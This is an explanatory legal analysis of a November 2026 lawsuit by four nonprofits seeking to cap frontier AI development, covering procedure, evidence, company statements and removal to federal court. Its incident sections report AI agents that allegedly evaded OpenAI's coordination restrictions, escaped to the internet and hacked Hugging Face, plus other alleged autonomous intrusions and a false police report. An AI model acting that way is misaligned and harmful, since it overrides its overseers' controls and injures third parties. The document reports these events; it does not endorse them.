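# Court proceedings and company responses in the November 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

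## The lawsuit and where it stood in early December 2026

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five leading AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from building AI systems more powerful than the ones they already have. The case concerns "frontier" AI, by which the plaintiffs mean the most capable systems. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

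As far as public reports show, only the plaintiffs have filed anything with the court. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, starts the civil lawsuit and sets out their allegations and requests. On 13 November, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), published on the unsigned website Bot Mutiny, stated that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The latest report on the case, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), dates from 18 November and mentions no answer from a company, transfer to federal court, motion, hearing or decision.

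A lack of press reports is weaker evidence than the docket, the court's list of filings, because reporters could have missed a routine filing in late November. They would be unlikely to miss a ruling or a motion to halt development immediately, given who the defendants are. In early December, the case appeared to be at its first step, with a complaint on file and no known decision.

### The parties and their lawyers

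The case is named after Irreplaceable Education Fund, the plaintiff listed first in the caption. The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a long-established consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns on children's safety online; and Future Tech Insights Inc., which does business as The Alliance for Secure AI.

On the other side are seven legal entities, because two of the five developers appear twice:

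- Anthropic PBC
- Google LLC
- Meta Platforms, Inc.
- OpenAI Group PBC and OpenAI Foundation
- SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp.

The choice of entity matters because an injunction, a court order that controls what a party does, applies to the parties to the case and those who act together with them. A plaintiff who sues the wrong company within a corporate group may win an order against a firm that trains no models. The plaintiffs named Google LLC but not its parent, Alphabet.

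Three lawyers are listed at the top of the complaint. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, practises at Platkin LLP in Newark. Jason Harrow is at Gerstein Harrow LLP in Los Angeles, and Tyler Whitmer is at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology in Washington. Harrow and Whitmer list California bar numbers. Platkin's name is instead marked "pro hac vice forthcoming", which means that he intends to ask the court for permission to appear in this one case as an out-of-state lawyer.

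### The incidents

The plaintiffs begin with past events and turn to extinction in the second paragraph. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped the protected environments where OpenAI was running them, found routes to the open internet and hacked into another company's online platform. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions.) The plaintiffs say OpenAI discovered this only days later.

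The commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) gives a fuller account of the episode in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally. It had set restrictions to keep the agents from coordinating, but they found ways to communicate. They then exploited software vulnerabilities, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, and Hugging Face has published its findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, have investigated parts of it. This evidence makes the allegation the hardest one in the complaint's opening pages for a defendant to deny.

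After July, the plaintiffs continue, news reports described several of the companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous cyberattacks and "loss of control" events. They pick out four:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database
- a false report to the Philadelphia Police Department
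- the bypassing of a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data

Some of these incidents are far more serious than others. One involved breaking into a health database and another getting around a paywall, while the New Mexico episode was only an attempt. According to the headlines of the news stories the plaintiffs cite, OpenAI's systems were behind the New Mexico and Australian episodes, and Anthropic's were behind those in Philadelphia and Georgia. None of the five incidents that open the complaint is tied to Google, Meta or SpaceXSI. For those three defendants, the opening pages rely mainly on statements by the companies' own executives and researchers, which is one reason such statements take up so much of the text.

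### The executives' warnings

The plaintiffs quote a leader or a document from each of the five developers. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that great companies would arise in the meantime. Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared AI development to summoning a demon in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. The plaintiffs also quote a paper by researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory, who considered it plausible that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks, would arrive by 2030, and who listed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The mildest quotation is from Mark Zuckerberg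 of Meta, about safety concerns that range from cybersecurity and biological risk to keeping humanity in control of superintelligence.

The most recent item was two days old when the plaintiffs filed. On 10 November Anthropic amended its registration statement, the disclosure document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. According to the plaintiffs' summary, Anthropic warned in the amendment that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. This warning carries more weight than a remark in an interview because a company can face liability for misstatements in such a filing. But lawyers draft the risk sections of these documents broadly to protect the company from later claims that it hid something, which is a reason to discount the warning somewhat.

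The plaintiffs use the quotations to show that the companies knew of the risks. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summed up the accusation as knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks. The plaintiffs say the companies tell the public that their technology could enable bioweapons and cyberattacks, or kill everyone, and that AI will soon begin to improve itself without human help. They add that independent experts agree with the companies. Yet the companies, they argue, do not fully understand how their systems work inside and know of no reliable way to make them act as intended. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies cannot protect the public and that the danger grows with each more capable model.

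The weakest step in the plaintiffs' argument is from not understanding AI systems to not being able to control them. Hetzscholdt, who finds the evidence of safety failures substantial, objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat the two as equivalent. Nobody can predict the behaviour of aircraft, medicines or financial markets with complete certainty either, and society permits them because people can assess, monitor and limit the risks. The plaintiffs' best reply is the July incident, in which agents got past limits that OpenAI had put in place. The complaint alone cannot settle the factual dispute over whether one or several such failures show that adequate control is impossible, or only that OpenAI's controls in July were inadequate.

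### The five practices and the order requested

A UCL claim needs a business practice to attack. Bot Mutiny lists five that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems
- developing AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computer systems
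- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The companies work on AI self-improvement and AGI in the laboratory, and the harm the plaintiffs fear from that work is mostly in the future. The hacking and escape items connect directly to the 2026 incidents. This difference will come up again when a court asks what makes each practice unlawful. The plaintiffs also allege that the companies' practices are a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a community shares, such as public health or safety. They point to past incidents as well as possible future harm, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story published by Claims Journal.

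The title of the complaint describes it as one "for injunctive relief", which means that the plaintiffs want an order and not compensation. News reports differ on how far the order would go. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press story, has the plaintiffs asking a judge to stop the development or deployment of "new AI models". Claims Journal has them seeking to bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The most specific account is EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), which breaks the request into two prohibitions:

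- The defendants may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems on the date of the complaint.
- The defendants may not use AI systems to conduct or direct, autonomously, research and development of more capable systems.

Hetzscholdt paraphrases the request in the same two parts and gives the same cut-off date, 12 November 2026. Because the accounts agree, this version is more likely to be accurate than the shorter ones. It is also narrower, since it would only cap capability. Existing products would stay on the market, and a company could presumably still release a cheaper or faster new model if it was no more capable than the best one it had in November.

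Both accounts are paraphrases, but the exact wording of an injunction matters because a party that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt of court. Neither paraphrase defines "more capable". A new model might write better software than its predecessor but do worse at something else. It is also unclear whether each company's ceiling would be its best public model or the best one it had running internally, and how much human direction would exempt a project from the ban on autonomous AI research. That ban could still matter if a judge found the capability ceiling too broad, because it covers only one method of development.

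### How a California civil case proceeds

After a plaintiff files a complaint, the court clerk assigns a case number and issues a summons. The plaintiff must then arrange service, the formal delivery of the summons and complaint to each defendant (seven in this case), and file proof of it. The California Rules of Court ordinarily allow 60 days from filing to serve every defendant and file the proofs, which makes the deadline in this case 11 January 2027.

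A defendant usually has 30 days to respond, counted from service rather than filing, so even a company served on the day the lawsuit was filed would have until mid-December. The lack of any reported response by 18 November, or by early December, therefore fits the ordinary timetable and does not suggest that the companies are ignoring the case or have chosen a strategy.

Once it has the papers, a defendant has several options. It can file an answer, which admits or denies the allegations one by one and raises defences. If federal law gives it grounds, it can carry out a removal, the transfer of the case from state court to federal court, and it needs no permission from the state judge to do so. The plaintiffs can then ask the federal judge for a remand, which sends the case back. Or the defendant can stay in state court and file a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint fails in law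 even if its facts are true. (Federal courts call the equivalent a motion to dismiss.)

At the demurrer stage, the judge would assume that the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, as the plaintiffs allege, and decide only whether California law gives the plaintiffs a claim on those facts. Any part of the complaint that states a valid claim would go forward. If no part does, the judge could end the case or let the plaintiffs rewrite the complaint.

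Discovery comes next, in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other. This phase may be uncomfortable for the companies even if they win, since the plaintiffs could ask for internal records of the 2026 incidents and the safety decisions around them. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute. If the case survives that too, it goes to trial. A judge would decide it without a jury, because California courts leave UCL claims for injunctions to judges. The plaintiffs could obtain a permanent injunction, the main kind of order their complaint seeks, only after winning at trial. The whole process commonly takes more than a year, not counting any appeal.

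A preliminary injunction controls a party's conduct until the court decides the case. A plaintiff can seek one at almost any time after filing suit, but must file a separate motion with evidence, usually sworn statements, and the defendants get a chance to oppose it at a hearing. Requesting an injunction at the end of the complaint is not enough by itself, because that request is for an order after the plaintiff wins.

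Filing a lawsuit and asking for a court order before trial are separate steps, as a Florida case shows. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September, according to Claims Journal, the state followed up with a motion to stop the company from building new models unless outsiders oversaw the work, and the judge had not ruled on it by mid-November. No report describes a comparable motion from the four nonprofits in San Francisco. Unless they have filed one without publicity, no judge there has yet been asked to stop anything before trial, and the lawsuit places no legal restraint on the five developers in the meantime.

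### The docket and the timeline

No public report gives a case number, names an assigned judge, mentions proof of service on any of the seven defendants or gives a hearing date. The copy of the complaint on the website of Platkin's firm has a blank where the case number should go, which is normal for a copy that lawyers prepare before the clerk processes the filing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | The four nonprofits file the complaint in San Francisco Superior Court and announce the lawsuit. The Associated Press is the first to report it. |
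| 13 November 2026 | The law and policy journal Just Security features the filing in its series of primary documents. Bot Mutiny reports no response from a defendant and no ruling. |
| 18 November 2026 | Australasian Lawyer publishes the latest report on the case, with no new court event. |
| 11 January 2027 | The ordinary 60-day period for serving all defendants and filing proof ends, if the case is still in state court and no judge has extended the time. |

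The next docket entry will probably be routine, such as a proof of service or an agreement between the lawyers to give the companies more time. A proof of service would be useful because it would set the date from which each company's time to respond or to move the case to federal court is counted.

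## What the companies have said and done since the filing

The five developers have said almost nothing in public about the lawsuit. None of them immediately responded to ABC News on 12 November. When Reuters asked, a Meta spokesperson declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal. Neither story quotes a lawyer or a trade group speaking for the companies.

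"Did not immediately respond" may cover only a few hours on the day of filing, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or SpaceXSI has decided to stay silent. Their other statements and actions are more informative. OpenAI has replied publicly to a similar request for a court order in Florida. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, which required it to disclose much about its plans and risks. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Google's DeepMind laboratory have all backed slower AI development, and a group of subscribers is now suing the four companies over that support.

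### Press statements, pleadings and silence

A company's press statement is not part of a court case. The company can change its position the next day, and if the plaintiffs later offer the statement as evidence, the company can explain or contradict it.

In California, if a company admits a fact in its answer to the complaint, the plaintiffs no longer have to prove it, and the company cannot dispute it for the rest of the case unless the judge allows an amendment. Defence lawyers therefore admit as little as they can. If the complaint is unverified, meaning the plaintiffs did not swear that it is true, a defendant may file a general denial, which rejects every allegation in a single sentence. The public may therefore learn very little from the first formal answer about what happened inside the companies. A demurrer would reveal more about the companies' legal arguments, but they would not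 be admitting anything by filing one, because a defendant accepts the alleged facts only for the purpose of the demurrer.

Silence has no legal effect before a response is due. After the deadline, the plaintiffs could ask the court to enter a default, which treats a company that has not responded as having admitted the factual allegations. These companies have large legal departments and are unlikely to let that happen. Under California evidence law, silence sometimes counts as agreement when a person hears an accusation that anyone would naturally deny. That rule is a poor fit for a refusal to discuss a pending lawsuit with a reporter, since lawyers routinely tell their clients to refuse.

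### OpenAI's response to similar lawsuits

OpenAI has come closest to stating a position on a court-ordered halt. After Florida asked a judge in September to restrict its new models, Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, described a pause in the training of its most capable models, which was to last until the company had added safeguards. Claims Journal also quotes Pusateri as saying governments have an important role in setting safety standards, and that OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

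That last remark is a complaint about being singled out. It is weaker against the nonprofits, who sued five developers at once, but it still applies, because an order against five American companies would leave their other competitors free to continue, including every developer abroad.

The pause is narrower than the order the nonprofits want. It covers training, so OpenAI could still release models it had already trained. In his reported remarks, Pusateri does not define "most capable" or identify the safeguards, and OpenAI decides when the safeguards are good enough. According to published paraphrases, the nonprofits' proposed ban has no exception for a company that improves its safeguards. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October took a position between the two. Besides financial penalties, they want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that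 those models are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment on those cases.

It is unclear whether the pause is still in effect. Claims Journal described it on 13 November without reporting that training had resumed, but a company can end a voluntary pause without announcing it. The release of a new OpenAI model would not show that the pause had ended, because developers usually finish training a model weeks or months before releasing it.

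The nonprofits could try to use Pusateri's statement in court. A spokesperson's job is to speak for the company, so OpenAI would have trouble disowning it. But California's Evidence Code bars plaintiffs from using safety measures that a defendant took after a harmful event to prove that the defendant was at fault for it. The rule exists because companies might otherwise hesitate to make things safer. The nonprofits could still offer the pause for another purpose, such as showing that a leading developer can stop training its best models and stay in business.

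California's attorney general has also sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and risks to the public, according to Scripps News' 17 November story *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI's formal response to that suit may be the best preview of its defence against the nonprofits, who also allege a public nuisance. If the attorney general sued in state court, the response would not be due before mid-December under the ordinary 30-day deadline.

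If the judge adopted the cut-off date that the nonprofits propose, a defendant might have to withdraw a model it has released since 12 November, even if customers already use it. The company could keep the model if it was running internally before the lawsuit and the judge counted internal models towards the ceiling.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic was in the last stage of its initial public offering when the nonprofits sued. The amended registration statement that the nonprofits quote dates from 10 November, two days before they filed the lawsuit, so it could not have described the suit. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the registration statement effective, which cleared the company to sell the shares. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale of 1.127 billion shares had closed. At the offering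 price of $83 a share, they were worth about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of the money went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders.

The lawsuit did not stop Anthropic from raising money through the sale. Investors' view of the nonprofits' chances cannot be inferred from the price, which also reflected everything else they knew about the company.

Anthropic may have had to tell those investors about the case, because US securities rules require a company to describe material pending lawsuits in its registration statement. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts weigh the probability against the size of the effect, a test the Supreme Court adopted in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Even if Anthropic's lawyers put the chance of a freeze at 1 per cent, an investor might still want to know about the case, because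 a cap on the capability of Anthropic's models would badly damage its core business.

Investors can also sue over a material omission, and courts judge the registration statement as it stood on the day it took effect. Anthropic therefore had six days to decide whether to add the lawsuit to the statement, and it had good reason to do so. The natural place to look for the company's own description of the case is the final prospectus, the document through which it sold the shares. Such descriptions are usually brief and often end with a promise to defend the case vigorously. They do not bind the company in the way a formal answer to the complaint does.

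Alphabet and Meta are also public companies. If they consider the lawsuit material, their next routine occasion to describe it will be their annual reports, which they normally publish in late January or February, after their financial years end in December.

What Anthropic told investors before the lawsuit may matter more to the nonprofits than what it says about the lawsuit. The registration statement it published in late October has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) also gave prominence to that warning. By contrast, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely, found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and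 tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. These accounts can both be right, because even a short passage in a very long document can make headlines. A short passage is also enough for the nonprofits to quote, though Anthropic's lawyers could point out how little of the filing it takes up.

Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's statements to investors as saying that recursive self-improvement, the nonprofits' first target, is its central business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. If the wording supports this reading, the nonprofits will not need internal documents to show that Anthropic intends to do what they want to stop. The same wording would also help Anthropic argue that a court order would seriously harm it.

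Anthropic expected some trouble from its openness, and warned investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The nonprofits' lawsuit creates a different problem by using the company's own warnings as evidence against it.

### When an executive's warning counts as evidence

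At trial, the plaintiffs would have to show that the hearsay rule does not bar the executives' quotations. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as evidence that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the speaker.

Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception to the hearsay rule that lets a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against that defendant. None of the executives is personally a defendant here, so the nonprofits would rely on section 1222, which covers statements by people a party authorised to speak for it on the subject. A California appeal court applied that section to senior executives in *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America* (1997). Whether a particular remark qualifies depends on the speaker's position and on what the company let that person speak about.

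Dario Amodei, speaking as Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Explaining the risks of AI in public is a regular part of that job, so a judge would probably find that Anthropic had authorised him to speak on the subject. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that he said it. Their complaint cites a Yahoo News article, which is also hearsay because it is a reporter's account. A recording or Amodei's testimony under oath would solve that problem.

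The exception would let the nonprofits use the estimate only against Anthropic, because Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI did not authorise Amodei to speak for them. Anthropic could also insist that the court hear the rest of the remark, since California law lets a party introduce the rest of a statement when its opponent has quoted only part of it. ABC News reported that Amodei put the chance that things go well at three in four.

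Even if the judge admits the estimate, it is weaker evidence than its prominence in the complaint suggests. It is strong evidence that Anthropic's chief executive believed the danger was serious, and the hearsay rule would be a smaller obstacle to using it that way because the plaintiffs would not need to show that the number is true. It is much weaker evidence of the danger itself. The estimate is a personal forecast with no published calculation behind it. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction or something far milder, and Amodei was talking about AI in general, including other companies' models and people's misuse of them.

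A judge deciding whether to order the freeze would also want to know how much it would reduce the risk, and Amodei's 25 per cent estimate doesn't show that. The reduction is the chance of disaster if the five companies continue minus the chance if they stop, and his figure is at most an estimate of the first. If a freeze slowed the whole field and brought the risk down to 10 per cent, the benefit would be 15 percentage points. If developers outside the lawsuit took over the lead, the risk might fall only to 24 per cent, or it might rise.

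A more basic problem with some of the other quotations is that they predate the companies' work on AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote alongside his remark about the end of the world. OpenAI did not exist until December of that year, so it cannot have authorised the post. Elon Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, when SpaceX had no AI division. The old quotations alone do little to prove what OpenAI or SpaceXSI knows today, but the plaintiffs could argue that both men brought their beliefs with them when they took charge of AI companies, or ask them under oath whether they still hold those views.

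Anthropic's warning about insurance is easier to use. The company made it in its own 10 November filing, so nobody can dispute its authority. But Anthropic was describing harm that could follow from a catastrophic incident, and a court could accept this without concluding that such an incident is likely.

If a defendant moves the case to federal court, the rules become slightly more favourable to the plaintiffs. The federal exception covers an employee's statements about matters within the scope of the job, even if the company never authorised the employee to speak for it. That would make it easier for the plaintiffs to use a paper by company researchers, such as the one from Google DeepMind.

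### The leaders who want to slow down

On 12 September 2026, two months before the nonprofits sued, Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation across the industry to slow AI development and strengthen safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all responded in agreement the same day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). (SpaceXAI is another name for SpaceX's AI business.)

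They disagreed on how to do it. Because talks between competitors could raise antitrust problems, Amodei wanted the US government to mediate "or at least enable" them. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would have to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

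PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's registration statement followed within weeks. As Mowshowitz reads the statement, Anthropic made clear in it that it would not slow down alone. It would voluntarily let outside evaluators into the company, but the other measures would have to apply across the industry.

The nonprofits can use this to argue that a court should not let development continue at full speed when the people who run these companies think it should slow down. The defence could answer that supporting a rule for everyone does not make it wise to follow that rule alone, or illegal to carry on without it. A developer may sincerely believe that the world is safest if all the leading companies slow down, and less safe if only the most cautious one does, because the others would then lead development. Similarly, a factory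 owner who campaigns for a stricter pollution limit can still legally operate under the existing one.

Companies that say they cannot slow down unless everyone does come close to conceding that voluntary restraint will fail and that someone with authority over all of them must step in. The nonprofits are asking a judge to be that authority for at least five of them. The companies could answer that they meant legislation or a federal regulator, with technical staff and rules for the whole country, and Altman's reply to the essay already suggests this.

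### The subscribers' antitrust lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to ABC News, they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through their public exchange on 12 September, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. The companies did not immediately comment on that lawsuit either.

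Two groups of plaintiffs are suing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, one for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development and the other for allegedly refusing to stop it. Meta is a defendant only in the nonprofits' case.

The two claims are less contradictory than they sound. The main federal ban on collusion, section 1 of the Sherman Act, applies to agreements between separate firms and does not require any firm to develop products at a particular speed. A company may slow down on its own or under a court order without agreeing to anything with a competitor. Similarly, a city can require every shop to close at eight, but the shops may break the law if they privately agree on that closing time to save on wages. If the nonprofits won their order and the subscribers won a ban on collusion, a company could obey both by freezing its models without making any deal with its rivals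 about the freeze.

Both groups could also lose. A judge might find that developing frontier AI is lawful and that four executives who praised an idea on the same day did not agree to carry it out. The subscribers need facts that point to an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct by competitors is not enough. Amodei's request for a waiver helps them by showing that he knew coordination was legally risky, but someone who asks for permission to hold talks has probably not yet made a deal. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait is more useful to the subscribers, though beginning safety work is not the same as promising to slow down.

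The two groups of plaintiffs are closer on safety than their claims suggest. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control safety. He objects to companies making these decisions among themselves. The nonprofits distrust the companies for much the same reason, and both groups want someone else to decide.

If the companies did make an agreement, a safety purpose would not automatically excuse it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because, under antitrust law, competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. An AI company that said it had agreed with rivals to slow down for the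 public's protection would have to show how its situation differs. Amodei's request for a waiver therefore addresses a real legal risk, and the companies have a reason to prefer rules imposed by a public body.

The main difficulty for the four companies is that lawyers in each case will read what the companies file in the other. The companies will want to show that they take the risks seriously and support restraint in the nonprofits' case, but that each is competing as hard as it can and has promised its rivals nothing in the subscribers' case. Anthropic's reported position, that it will slow down only if the industry does, can hurt it in both cases. The nonprofits can cite it as proof that Anthropic will not stop without a court order, and the subscribers can call it an offer to rivals.

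A settlement could bring the two cases into conflict. If the five developers settled the nonprofits' lawsuit by jointly promising to limit the capability of their models for a year, they would be competitors agreeing to restrict what they offer, and a judge's approval would not necessarily protect that agreement from an antitrust claim. Settlements that each company negotiated without consulting the others would carry less risk, but a company willing to slow down only if its rivals do would have little reason to sign one.

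## Whether the case belongs in state or federal court

No published report describes a company removing the case to federal court, but a removal is easy to miss because the company only has to file a notice in federal court, tell the plaintiffs and give the state court a copy. OpenAI removed Florida's lawsuit in the summer of 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic removed a lawsuit that Reddit had filed in the same San Francisco court as this case. Federal judges sent both lawsuits back to state court.

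Removing the case to federal court would immediately stop the state proceedings, which could resume only if a federal judge sent the case back. The case would go to the Northern District of California, where the subscribers filed their antitrust lawsuit. The nonprofits would then have to meet the federal rules on standing and, eventually, the federal test for an injunction. If the judge found that they lacked standing, the case would have to return to state court, so a company could not use removal to get it dismissed on that ground. Removal would most reliably cause delay, which benefits the companies as long as no order restrains them.

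### The deadlines

Section 412.20 of California's Code of Civil Procedure gives a defendant 30 days after service to respond. A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1446, separately gives it 30 days to remove the case to federal court. In *Murphy Brothers v. Michetti Pipe Stringing* (1999), the Supreme Court held that the removal period starts with formal service, so a company that has only read the complaint online still has its full 30 days.

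If the plaintiffs handed the papers to Anthropic's agent on Friday 13 November, counting would start the next day and the thirtieth day would be Sunday 13 December. State and federal rules both move a weekend deadline to the next court day, so Monday 14 December would be the deadline both for responding and for removing the case to federal court.

The deadline to respond is easy to extend. The two sides can agree on 15 more days without asking the judge, and the judge can allow more. California also requires a defendant to discuss a planned demurrer with the plaintiffs before filing it, and gives an automatic 30-day extension if the lawyers cannot meet in time. Neither an agreement between the lawyers nor an extension from the state court changes the removal deadline. In the example, the automatic extension would move Anthropic's response to 13 January 2027, but the company could remove the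 case only until 14 December.

Each defendant has 30 days from the date it is served to remove the case to federal court. If the plaintiffs served the last company on 11 January, that company could remove until 10 February, and the others could join it even if their own time had run out. On most grounds for removal, every served defendant must consent. The companies would also get another chance to remove if the plaintiffs later added a federal claim to the complaint.

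### Diversity of citizenship

Federal courts can hear a case that involves only state law if the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. The case would meet the amount requirement, since courts in California can value an injunction by what it would cost the defendant to obey. Citizenship would be a problem because no plaintiff may be a citizen of the same state as any defendant. A corporation is a citizen of two states if it incorporated in one and has its headquarters in another. A limited liability company (LLC) has the citizenship of each of its owners.

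Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, and Meta in Menlo Park. Google LLC belongs to a holding company within Alphabet, which is also based in California. Diversity would therefore fail if even one of the nonprofits had its headquarters in California or was incorporated in Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated. The list of parties at the top of the complaint does not give the four nonprofits' home states, so a company would have to look them up.

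Even with complete diversity, the defendants probably could not move the case to federal court on that ground alone. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1441(b)(2), a defendant cannot remove a case on diversity alone if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Congress created diversity jurisdiction largely to protect outsiders from local bias, and a San Francisco company sued in San Francisco does not need that protection. SpaceXSI may be from out of state, depending on where its two entities are based and who owns them, but it could not remove the case on diversity alone either once the plaintiffs had served one of the Californian companies.

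The words "and served" leave a possible loophole. Some defendants watch court filings and remove a case before the plaintiff has served any local defendant, a tactic lawyers call snap removal. Federal appeals courts in New York, Philadelphia and New Orleans have allowed it because of the statute's wording. Judges who reject it argue that Congress added "and served" to stop plaintiffs from naming a local defendant they never meant to pursue, not to reward defendants for removing quickly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, left the question open in *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024), and trial judges in California have disagreed about it.

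Snap removal would still require complete diversity, and the companies can use it only until the plaintiffs serve the first Californian company, so experienced plaintiffs' lawyers usually serve local defendants quickly. A separate federal law relaxes the diversity rules for large class actions, but the nonprofits are not suing on behalf of a class.

### Federal issues in a state-law complaint

The other main way into federal court is a claim that arises under federal law. Judges look for one in the plaintiff's complaint and ignore the defences, even if a federal defence is expected to decide the case. The title of Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint names only the Unfair Competition Law. According to Australasian Lawyer, the nonprofits say the companies violated it by endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems. Those allegations closely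 follow the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code, so this part of the case appears to rest entirely on state law.

A state-law claim can occasionally qualify as federal because of an issue inside it. In *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), a company sued under state law to recover land that the federal tax authority had seized and sold. Its whole case depended on whether the authority had given the kind of notice that federal tax law required, and the Supreme Court allowed removal. In *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), the Court restated the test in four parts. The federal issue must be:

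- necessarily raised by the claim
- actually disputed
- substantial, meaning important to the federal system as a whole and not just to these parties
- suitable for a federal court to decide without upsetting the division of work between state and federal courts

This test is relevant because the UCL lets plaintiffs enforce other laws, including federal ones. The nonprofits' claim about AI systems that hack other people's computers is the most likely to raise a federal issue, since hacking can violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It can also violate section 502 of California's Penal Code. If the nonprofits rely on both laws, they could win under the California statute alone, so the claim would not necessarily raise the federal issue.

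If the nonprofits relied only on the federal Act, the companies would have a respectable argument for federal court, because it matters well beyond San Francisco whether that Act makes a developer responsible for a break-in that its AI agent carried out without instructions. The nonprofits could answer that plaintiffs often base UCL claims on federal statutes, and that moving all of those cases there would upset the division of work between state and federal courts that the fourth part of the test protects. More simply, they could delete the federal parts of their complaint after removal and have the case sent back to state court, as *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* (2025) allows.

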